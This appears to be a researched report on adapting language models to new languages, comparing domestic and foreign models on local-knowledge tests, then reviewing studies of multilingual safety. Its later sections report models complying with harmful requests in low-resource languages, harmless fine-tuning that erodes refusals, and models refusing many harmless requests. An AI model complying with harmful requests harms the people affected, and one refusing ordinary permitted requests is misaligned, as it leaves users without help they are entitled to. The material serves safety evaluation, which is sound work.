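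Most problems in these tests need only short solutions. Current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and neither project tested whether adapted models can still do this. A developer who wants to keep this ability would probably need to include long worked solutions in the replay data and test the model's long reasoning in both languages.

### Knowledge and dialects missing from both sources

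About one in a thousand documents in the Armenian corpus (4,533 in total) is in Western Armenian, the variety that many people in the diaspora speak. The translated problems are all in Eastern Armenian. Replay, LoRA and frozen layers can preserve only Gemma's existing ability in Western Armenian, which may have been very limited.

Merging has the same limit, because a mixture of the original and adapted models can combine an ability from one with vocabulary from the other, but it can't supply a regional word or local custom absent from both models' training data. A model might infer some Western Armenian from the Eastern variety, although Ahuja and Blevins's experiment with held-out languages shows that training on a close relative can also make a model worse. To serve Western Armenian speakers reliably, a developer needs more text in their variety, either for training or for a searchable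 collection like SILO's datastore.

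## Domestic models tested on their own country and on others

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, such as the share of English in the training data. A ministry choosing between finished models can't do that, because the models differ in corpus, size, base model and post-training (the instruction tuning and other training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant). A difference in scores can therefore have several causes. But people use finished models, and testing them can at least show whether a domestic model answers questions about its own country more accurately than a foreign one does.

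### Ten models and six languages

Chae and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models on questions about six countries. Each country had a set of 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in its main language, mostly from naturalisation tests, school and civil service exams, and quiz sites. In one Korean question, the model has to pick which of four holidays was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. These are accuracies in percent for nine of the models:

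| Model (country) | English | French | Chinese | Korean | Thai | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (US) | 100.00 | 98.10 | 81.65 | 87.59 | 72.69 | 95.05 |
| Mistral-123B (France) | 99.00 | 95.24 | 67.89 | 57.24 | 56.39 | 81.19 |
| Qwen2-72B (China) | 99.00 | 90.48 | 85.32 | 55.86 | 63.88 | 74.26 |
| HyperClovaX (South Korea) | 85.00 | 90.48 | 54.13 | 71.72 | 46.70 | 61.39 |
| Llama 3 8B (US) | 97.00 | 81.90 | 45.87 | 37.93 | 47.14 | 62.38 |
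| Qwen2-7B (China) | 95.00 | 89.52 | 85.32 | 42.76 | 47.58 | 57.43 |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | 91.00 | 69.52 | 53.21 | 44.83 | 38.77 | 45.54 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (Thailand) | 93.00 | 85.71 | 46.79 | 35.86 | 45.82 | 61.39 |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B (Sweden) | 83.00 | 73.33 | 30.28 | 22.76 | 22.47 | 61.39 |

Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 are both adaptations of Llama 3, so Llama 3 8B is the natural baseline. The Norwegian questions were the closest match for Nordic-Llama3, a Swedish model. It scored 61.39 on them and Llama 3 scored 62.38, a difference of one question in 101. On the Thai questions, Nordic-Llama3 scored 22.47 against Llama 3's 47.14, and it also scored lower than Llama 3 in the other four languages. Typhoon stayed within four points of Llama 3 in every language, but it still answered three fewer Thai questions correctly. Fifty of the 227 Thai questions covered general subjects such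 as mathematics and science. Excluding those, Typhoon answered five fewer correctly than Llama 3.

HyperClovaX, which Naver trained mainly on Korean text, is better evidence for local training. It scored 71.72 on the Korean questions, higher than every non-Korean model in the table except GPT-4o and about 16 points higher than Qwen2-72B. But on the Thai questions, it scored 17 points lower than Qwen2-72B.

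Across all ten models, average accuracy was 77.33% on home questions and 64.95% on the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.108). This comparison is crude because some tests were much easier than others. Every model scored at least 83% in English, for example, which gave the two American models an easy home test. One can correct for both the difficulty of the test and the general strength of the model:

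home advantage = home score − model's average − test's average + overall average

For HyperClovaX, this gives 71.7 − 68.2 − 49.0 + 67.0 = 21.5 points. Typhoon's home advantage is 3.7 points. Eight of the ten models have a positive home advantage, so models do seem to benefit somewhat from being tested on their own country. But Nordic-Llama3 has a home advantage of 14.2 points even though it is no better than Llama 3 in Norwegian, because it is much worse at everything else. As with the robustness gap, the scores themselves matter as well as the difference.

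These results can't show how much of any difference is due to the training text. With 101 questions, the margin of error on a score of 61% is nearly 10 points either way. The Llama 3 in the table is Meta's own chat version. The adapted models had different instruction tuning, which could account for some of Nordic-Llama3's losses. Naver hasn't disclosed HyperClovaX's size, so outsiders can't compare it with a foreign model of the same size.

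The models also date from 2024, and the ranking was already changing by the end of that year. In an additional test, Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.02 in Korean, slightly more than HyperClovaX. The Korean model Exaone 3.5 32B scored 75.19 with less than half as many parameters as Llama 3.3, but trailed it by 26 points in Thai and 24 in Norwegian.

### Answers rated by native speakers

Chae and colleagues also had 15 native speakers, two or three per country, rate longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. Some answers were about local customs, such as how a business visitor to Thailand can avoid touching people in ways that cause offence. The others continued a passage from a well-known novel.

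Nordic-Llama3 did very badly on written answers about Norwegian customs, averaging 1.3 for fluency and 1.8 for fit with local norms, compared with 2.6 and 2.9 for Llama 3. The two models had scored only one question apart on the multiple-choice test, but picking a letter takes far less command of Norwegian than writing several paragraphs.

Typhoon's results were more favourable to local training. Its answers about Thai customs scored 3.0 for fluency, against 1.0 for Llama 3's, although Llama 3 scored slightly higher for fit with Thai norms (3.5 against 3.0). HyperClovaX's Korean was about as fluent as GPT-4o's. It scored lower for cultural fit on customs (4.3 against 4.8) and higher on the novel (4.7 against 4.3). There were few raters and their agreement was only fair to moderate, so differences of half a point mean little, but Typhoon's two-point lead in fluency is more convincing.

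Chae and colleagues also found that domestic models were often easier than leading models to manipulate into giving harmful answers, and that both adaptations of Llama 3 were more vulnerable than Llama 3 itself.

### Which abilities come from local text

Comparing many models can partly separate the effect of local text from the peculiarities of any one model. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) compared 35 Japanese, English and multilingual models on 19 tests. Some of the Japanese models were English models trained further on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese, while others were trained from scratch. All were base models, so differences in instruction tuning didn't affect the results.

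If a skill carries over between languages, models that are good at it in English should also be good at it in Japanese. English and Japanese scores were strongly correlated for exam subjects (0.91), school mathematics (0.94) and programming (0.98). But scores on most English tests correlated negatively with scores on NIILC, a test of general knowledge that includes Japanese history, geography and society, and had almost no correlation with scores on translation from English into Japanese.

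Saito and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which summarizes most of the differences between models in a few underlying scores. The largest component explained 65% of the variation and affected nearly all the tests, including Japanese reading comprehension and common sense. The second explained 15% and mainly affected knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese.

To see where these abilities came from, they estimated each model's computing budget for each language by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens in that language. These are the correlations with the logarithm of the budget:

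| Component | English budget | Japanese budget |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.92 | Weak |
| Knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese | 0.16 | 0.78 |

A developer therefore needs Japanese text to improve a model's knowledge of Japan, but can use English text to improve its mathematics. Saito and colleagues found the same components when they left out the models that had started from English ones. The models with the lowest and highest scores on the Japanese component were about 40 percentage points apart on NIILC, a large practical difference in local knowledge.

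This study is observational, whereas Mímir trained its own models for the comparison. Japanese developers may, for instance, have chosen their texts more carefully than foreign companies did, and models from the same family aren't independent. The study also didn't test dialect or careless spelling, so the Japanese component might include more abilities than these 19 tests reveal.

### How translated questions can mislead

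Another weakness of the very high correlations is that the Japanese tests of exam subjects, mathematics and programming are translations of the English ones. Saito and colleagues checked whether using the same questions had inflated the correlations, and found that chance variation between different sets of questions would be too small to matter. But their check doesn't cover the effect of the questions' subject matter. A model can use knowledge from English text to answer a question about the United States Senate, even when the question is translated into perfect Japanese. A Japanese exam in politics might depend much more on knowledge from Japanese text.

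Translated tests therefore tend to favour broad models. They can also contain translation errors and lose local idioms and customs, as Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) explain in *SEA-NLI*. The English originals may have been in a model's training data, which would help the model even if the translations were not. Professional translators also write carefully edited sentences, unlike many of the people who will use the model.

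Conversely, models can score lower on local questions when these are translated into English. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write more than 23,000 questions about Latin America from Wikipedia articles in Spanish and Portuguese. On the questions from Spanish-speaking countries, all nine models they tested scored 0.7 to 4.7 points lower after machine translation into English. The translation may have lost something, such as the exact meaning of a slang word, or the models may recall local facts more easily in Spanish. On the Brazilian questions, six models scored lower in English and three scored slightly higher.

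Translation is still useful for finding out why a model fails. Chomphooyod and colleagues wrote each of their questions in English and in one of eight Southeast Asian languages. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow, a variety of durian, from a Thai fruit stall, and the question is whether he has bought bedding. If a model answers correctly in English but not in Thai, the problem is probably its Thai, whereas errors in both languages suggest that it lacks information about the fruit. Across 17 models, 8% to 26% of answers were wrong in both languages. Between 3% and 31% were wrong only in the local language, with the highest figure for Llama 3.1 8B.

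Tests written separately for each country avoid foreign content, but their scores can't be compared across languages, as in Chae and colleagues' study. A developer needs local tests to measure local knowledge and matched translations to measure lost abilities.

### SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts foreign models to the languages of Southeast Asia under the name SEA-LION. Google researchers tested one of these models against Gemma 3 27B, the model it came from. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, had professionals translate existing tests into the 12 languages of their benchmark wherever a version was missing. The table gives average scores, with Gemma 3 first and SEA-LION second:

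| Task | English | Four high-resource languages | Eight low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 96.0 / 96.0 | 91.7 / 92.7 | 83.6 / 83.8 |
| Science | 79.2 / 78.1 | 76.2 / 76.2 | 71.5 / 71.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 85.5 / 85.6 | 79.9 / 80.1 | 73.9 / 74.4 |
| Summarising | 33.1 / 33.0 | 33.5 / 33.0 | 29.7 / 28.8 |

The two models score almost the same, so SEA-LION avoided the kind of damage that Nordic-Llama3 suffered but gained very little on these tasks. Google makes Gemma, so the testers weren't entirely neutral. Sailor2, another regional model, did worse. It has 20 billion parameters but scored 34.3 on science in the low-resource languages, while Gemma 3 12B scored 63.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a commercial Google model, scored 86.1 there, less than half a point below its English score.

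On the *SEA-NLI* questions about local culture, the same SEA-LION model scored only slightly higher than Gemma 3. These questions may capture SEA-LION's advantage better than the translated tests do, since local text mainly adds local knowledge. In the regional languages, SEA-LION got 87.51 against 87.16 on the normal questions and 77.53 against 76.85 on the hard ones. A smaller SEA-LION built on Qwen gained more, 2.69 and 4.86 points. AI Singapore's researchers helped write this test, but native speakers from all eight countries checked the questions.

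Chomphooyod and colleagues also gave the unadapted Gemma a short summary of the relevant topic and told it to answer as someone from that culture. This raised its score on the normal questions to 89.99, a much larger gain than adaptation had produced. On the hard questions it scored 77.59, about the same as SEA-LION scored without the summary.

The newest version shows much larger gains, but on AI Singapore's own test suite. AI Singapore adapted two Nvidia models and tested them in seven languages, using questions written by native speakers where possible (*SEA-LION-v4.8*, 2026). A score of zero is equivalent to guessing.

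| Language | Nvidia 30B | SEA-LION 30B | Nvidia 120B | SEA-LION 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |

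The gains are largest in Burmese and Tamil, where the original models were weakest. This is roughly what one would expect if adaptation helps most with languages the base model had barely learned. The Tamil gain is also impressive because the team kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. But the training involved much more than local text. A teacher model with 550 billion parameters corrected the new models' answers, and the team merged the new models with other Nvidia models at the end.

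The Filipino result shows how hard it is to find the cause of an improvement. The continued pretraining included no dedicated Filipino text, and AI Singapore attributes the improvement to transfer from other languages. However, the instructions used later in training included Filipino, so they could explain some of the improvement.

A model can also improve overall in a target language while getting worse at some tasks. The 30-billion-parameter model's general knowledge score fell from 61.58 to 53.28 in Malay and from 63.33 to 55.50 in Vietnamese, even though its overall score rose in both languages. The tests cover only Southeast Asian languages, so they don't measure whether the model's English got worse.

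### Latam-GPT

Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 to counter US-centric bias in AI, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). The model starts from Llama 3.1 70B and continues on about 230 billion words of text from Latin America. CENIA released the weights in June without any test results, so Araujo (2026), in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, tested the model himself in Spanish. All the models in his comparison are instruction-tuned:

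| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |

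Latam-GPT came first on CHOCLO, a set of nearly 105,000 questions built by the Latam-GPT project itself. Araujo concludes that the regional corpus supplied facts that the newer models had not been trained on. But the corpus can explain only a small part of the lead, because Llama 3.1, which never trained on it, was already 6.3 points ahead of Gemma 4, and Latam-GPT scored only 1.9 points higher than Llama 3.1. Larger models usually store more obscure facts, so much of the lead over Gemma and Qwen may be due to size. On Trueque, a set of 500 human-reviewed questions, Gemma 4 was well ahead of both 70-billion-parameter models.

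Alongside this small gain, Latam-GPT scored 16 points lower than Llama 3.1 in academic subjects and 10 points lower in mathematics. It roughly matched Llama only on a fourth general test, of medical exam questions (51.2 against 50.4). Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting during continued pretraining. He points out that instruction tuning normally raises scores on academic subjects a little, so it is unlikely to have caused such a drop. But Meta's instruction tuning may have been better than CENIA's. Testing Latam-GPT's weights from before instruction tuning would show which explanation is right, but CENIA hasn't released them. Testing Meta's base model on the same questions would also help, because if it scored about 46 in academic subjects, there would have been little forgetting.

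Another Chilean model, PatagonIA, scored 82.0% on Karmim and colleagues' questions from Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini (81.5%) but below two of the general models from France's Mistral (83.9% and 85.4%). Every model in the comparison did better on questions about Spain, where PatagonIA scored 86.9%. A Chilean developer who collects Spanish text without regard to country may therefore end up with a model that answers questions about Spain more accurately than questions about Chile.

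General models have also performed best within Spain. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which combines 66 datasets in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician from 13 research groups, ranks versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 highest among 50 models.

A developer who mainly wants local facts can let a general model look them up instead of training it on them. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tried this on the Latin American questions with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The graph removed 72% of the base model's errors, and 78% when they built it with the test in mind. Ordinary text retrieval did slightly better than even the tailored graph. If a model had started at 75% accuracy, a 72% cut in errors would bring it to 93%. These questions suit the method unusually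 well because they all came from Wikipedia articles. Other local knowledge, such as how people in a particular valley address their grandparents, may never have been written down.

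## Whether safety training carries over to the new language

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals, mostly in English. The model has to recognise new harmful requests from these examples, and a request in Basque or Lao can be too different from them for it to do so. Adapting the model to a new language can also weaken the refusals it has already learned, even when the new training text is harmless. Chae and colleagues found two adaptations of Llama 3 easier to manipulate into harmful answers than Llama 3 itself, and either problem could have been the cause.

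Researchers usually report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. A model could get a perfect score of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

### Languages that safety training missed

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on harmful requests in 60 languages. They built the requests from templates, which are sentences with gaps. To take an invented example, "Write a speech in praise of ..." is harmful if the gap contains a terrorist group and harmless if it contains a football club. Their translated requests fill the gap with a general harmful term, while their localised ones name a real group, event or institution from the culture in question. These are percentages for six of the models:

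| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Harmful compliance, translated | Harmful compliance, localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |

A developer who tested only in English would choose Olmo over Gemma 4, although Gemma was much safer in the other languages. GPT-OSS almost never complied with a harmful request, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. Localised requests exposed different weaknesses from translated ones, though they were not generally harder for the models. With the wording held fixed, both versions succeeded on fewer than half of the harmful behaviours on which at least one did.

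Another language model judged all these answers. For Apertus 8B, the difference between English and the other languages reversed when one of two alternative judges scored the answers, so the smaller gaps in the table may not be real.

Other tests also show that some models refuse too little and others too much. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, compared two models in 11 languages besides English. Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), where human annotators made the final judgments, safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English, and the gap varied with the type of harm.

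The same model can become more or less cautious in a new language, depending on the prompt. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that when researchers switched cultural questions from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish, models refused less often when told to answer as a local person and more often when told to answer as an observer. One would expect this if the models had learned from English examples which questions are risky.

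### When a harmless answer is not a refusal

A model may also comply with few harmful requests because it is bad at the language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. On requests that it could attempt in all six languages tested, it gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in the other languages.

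In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help with the request. A model could stop at once or fetch the page and then answer. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% of the same requests in six other languages.

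Qwen 2.5 3B, one of the smallest models, fetched nearly every page in Lao and Haitian Creole. It did not fetch the page in only about 18 replies in Lao and 15 in Haitian Creole. Of these, four in Lao (22.2%) and three in Haitian Creole (20.0%) were refusals. In most of the others, the model misunderstood the request or said it had trouble with the language.

A larger audit covered answers that models gave after fetching the page and that a judge had labelled not harmful. The table shows what percentage of them were refusals:

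| Language of the request | Four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | 90.9 |
| Chinese | 60.8 | 81.6 |
| Hindi | 47.9 | 92.2 |
| Swahili | 43.6 | 82.4 |
| Haitian Creole | 42.1 | 85.5 |
| Igbo | 27.3 | 65.6 |
| Lao | 23.3 | 88.2 |

Most of the small models' remaining answers were unusable. In a separate test, these models could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the requests in the four languages with the least text online. After fetching a page, they complied with harmful requests less often in those languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%), but refused about equally often. The commercial models understood far more, and their harmful compliance rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in those languages. A language model sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and nobody checked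 its labels by hand.

Adapting a model to a language can make it comply with more harmful requests, even if it remains just as likely to refuse the ones it understands. Suppose a model understands 40 of 100 harmful requests in Lao and refuses half of those, so it complies with 20. After adaptation it understands 90 and still refuses half, so it complies with 45. A developer who looked only at harmful compliance, which more than doubled, would wrongly conclude that adaptation had damaged the refusals.

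### Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing dangerous. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat this as a case of catastrophic forgetting. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look suspicious. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on school mathematics, film reviews or Python code, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with continual-learning methods, which aim to train a model on one task after another without forgetting.

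The most reliable of these methods, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores some of the safety examples together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning it minimises

total loss = loss on the new task + λ · average of (current score − stored score)²

The second term penalises the model for changing its predictions on harmful requests, much as Marek and colleagues' penalty did for general text. In each cell of this table, the first figure is harmful compliance and the second is accuracy on the new task, both in percent:

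| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Keeping internal representations close to the old ones | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Penalising changes to important weights | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Merging | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

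After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 school mathematics problems, a model helped with two thirds of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on film reviews did far less damage, possibly because reviews call for a one-word label, whereas mathematics and code train the model to write a full answer to whatever it receives. DER prevented nearly all of the damage but lowered scores on the new task by one to three points.

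Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in harsher runs, in which a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. In those runs, models trained with DER refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, while models trained with the method that preserves internal representations refused at most 3.0%. In the mathematics runs, DER kept harmful compliance at 3.5% with only 50 stored examples, compared with 2.3% with 250. Native speakers of a small language could write 50 examples in a few days. But all three tasks were in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether English examples would protect refusals in another language.

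### Fine-tuning in one language and refusing in another

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small models on 1,000 harmless instructions in each of nine languages. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning with 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the fine-tuning language. Native speakers had checked the translated requests and rewritten some.

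After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, the same model generally became slightly more cautious after fine-tuning in other languages, so an English test would have missed the problem. Llama 3.2 3B complied with more harmful requests in English whichever language it was fine-tuned in, but its compliance in the local language rose in only about half of the cases. Qwen3 0.6B mostly complied less, perhaps because fine-tuning had damaged it so badly that it answered fewer requests of any kind. Changes in exam scores didn't predict changes in safety.

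Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, ran a similar test and then asked people to check the result. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier then labelled its answers to 291 harmful requests. The changes are in percentage points:

| Language | Flagged as harmful before | Change | Refused before | Change |
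|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | 71.1% | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | 59.8% | −10.3 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 | 50.9% | −9.3 |

The Korean figure rose about as much when the training data contained no Korean. Refusals also became rarer in Swahili, which was never in the training data, but the share of flagged answers hardly changed. The model's Swahili may have been too poor for its extra answers to do harm. However, English shows a milder version of the same pattern, and the extra answers there were presumably safe. In Swahili, the classifier agreed with the team's own labels too rarely to settle the question.

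Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. They found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with 14.1 points from the classifier for the same training run. One of the researchers also read samples and found smaller increases that weren't statistically significant. The classifier had also become 5.5 points more likely to flag Korean answers to harmless requests, so its results partly reflected the fine-tuned model's style. The loss of safety in Korean is probably real, but the classifier overstated it.

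Adding 47 of the model's own refusals to the training data, each included five times, reduced the Korean increase more than a specialised method that adjusts the gradients did. Adding the refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Safety training in many languages

Developers can also give a model new safety training that covers more languages. Neuwinger and colleagues used their templates to produce harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages. They fine-tuned three chat models on a mixture that was about a quarter safety data, including harmless requests with helpful answers. They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. The test requests came from a different source and covered 16 further languages. Each cell gives percentages before and after training:

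| Model | Harmful compliance, 43 trained languages | Harmful compliance, 16 held-out languages | Over-refusal outside English | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 / 1.1 | 11.0 / 2.3 | 10.3 / 6.3 | 63.3 / 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 / 2.8 | 15.1 / 3.3 | 2.7 / 19.8 | 83.0 / 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 / 2.0 | 16.0 / 2.1 | 4.5 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 68.5 |

The harmful compliance averages exclude English, the 44th language. Safety improved almost as much in the held-out languages as in the trained ones, which is encouraging for languages with no safety data of their own. But the training also made all three models much worse at mathematics and increased Olmo's over-refusal sevenfold. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions in their mixture partly caused the loss in mathematics.

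Some languages did worse than the averages suggest. In Basque, one of the held-out languages, Apertus's harmful compliance fell from 22.1% to 0.0% on localised requests and from 13.7% to 1.7% on translated ones. But its over-refusal rose from 3.4% to 12.3%, even though its average over-refusal rate across languages fell. Its over-refusal also rose in Irish and Welsh, which were also held out, and Olmo's and Llama's rose in all three languages. The models seem to have learned to refuse in these languages without learning equally well what to refuse. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

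In Zulu, another held-out language, Apertus's harmful compliance fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Olmo's rose from 5.8% to 23.1% in Amharic, even though Amharic was in the training data. Olmo may rarely have written usable Amharic before the training, which could then have made it more capable of harm, as in the Lao example.

The same approach can work for a local variety of a language that a model already handles. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) reports that safety fine-tuning for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, cut the rate of toxic output on a separate test from 19.5% to 9.8% and barely affected general performance.

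### Why refusals carry over, and how far

One explanation for the gains in held-out languages is that a model uses some of the same internal components to refuse in every language. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for answering ordinary ones. They traced the connections between these neurons in neighbouring layers, which they call safety pathways. Each language's pathways partly overlapped with those for English. Disabling the shared part in Llama 3.1 8B raised compliance with harmful requests in languages other than English from 31% to 53% on one test, while disabling the same number of random connections had almost no effect.

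Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights on the English pathways, less than 1% of the model, with refusals in English and other languages. A short derivation shows when this should help. If g_E and g_L are the gradients of the refusal loss in English and in language L, restricted to the shared weights, one small training step changes the loss in L by about

−η · (g_E · g_L + α · |g_L|²)

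where η is the learning rate and α is the weight given to data in L. The first term is the help from English. It is large if the two gradients point the same way, and it can even do harm if they point in opposite directions. The second term comes from data in L itself and can only help. Data in a third language would add another term like the first.

Training on English refusals alone did not reduce harmful compliance on a multilingual test for every model. It lowered Gemma 2 9B's average rate from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding other languages lowered it to 2.3%. Qwen3 8B's rate was 23.4% after English-only training, no better than before, but adding other languages brought it down to 8.3%.

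A language can benefit from safety training even without safety data of its own. Miao and colleagues also retrained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one language and testing on it. Harmful compliance in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average. Bengali had the highest rate after training, 7.3%, down from 13.0%. These results and those for held-out languages in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment suggest that a developer with no safety data in the local language should at least train on refusals in several others.

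### The test that is missing

None of these experiments shows what happens to safety when a developer continues a model's pretraining on billions of tokens of local text. Hawkins et al. and Nikkumbh et al. tested the same models before and after training, but they trained them on at most a few thousand instructions and used translated harmful requests. The localised requests in Neuwinger et al.'s test name real local groups, but a language model wrote them from English templates. The National Library of Norway also tested the safety of Borealis, but it had only fine-tuned that model.

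Studies of continued pretraining hint at ways to preserve safety, though they tested mostly in English. *Chat Vector* (2023) took models adapted to another language and added the weight difference between a chat model and its base model. The resulting models produced less toxic text in English. *BYOL* (2026) found that merging helped adapted models keep the original model's English-based behaviour on bias and toxicity, but warned that merging alone is unlikely to make a model safe in many languages.

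To fill the gap for Norwegian, native speakers could write harmful requests as people in Norway would phrase them, some of them in dialect, and pair each with a harmless request in similar words. The developer would give both sets to the original chat model and the adapted one. Raters who don't know which model wrote each answer would then label it as help, a refusal or unusable. About 300 harmful requests should be enough to detect an increase as large as the one in Korean.
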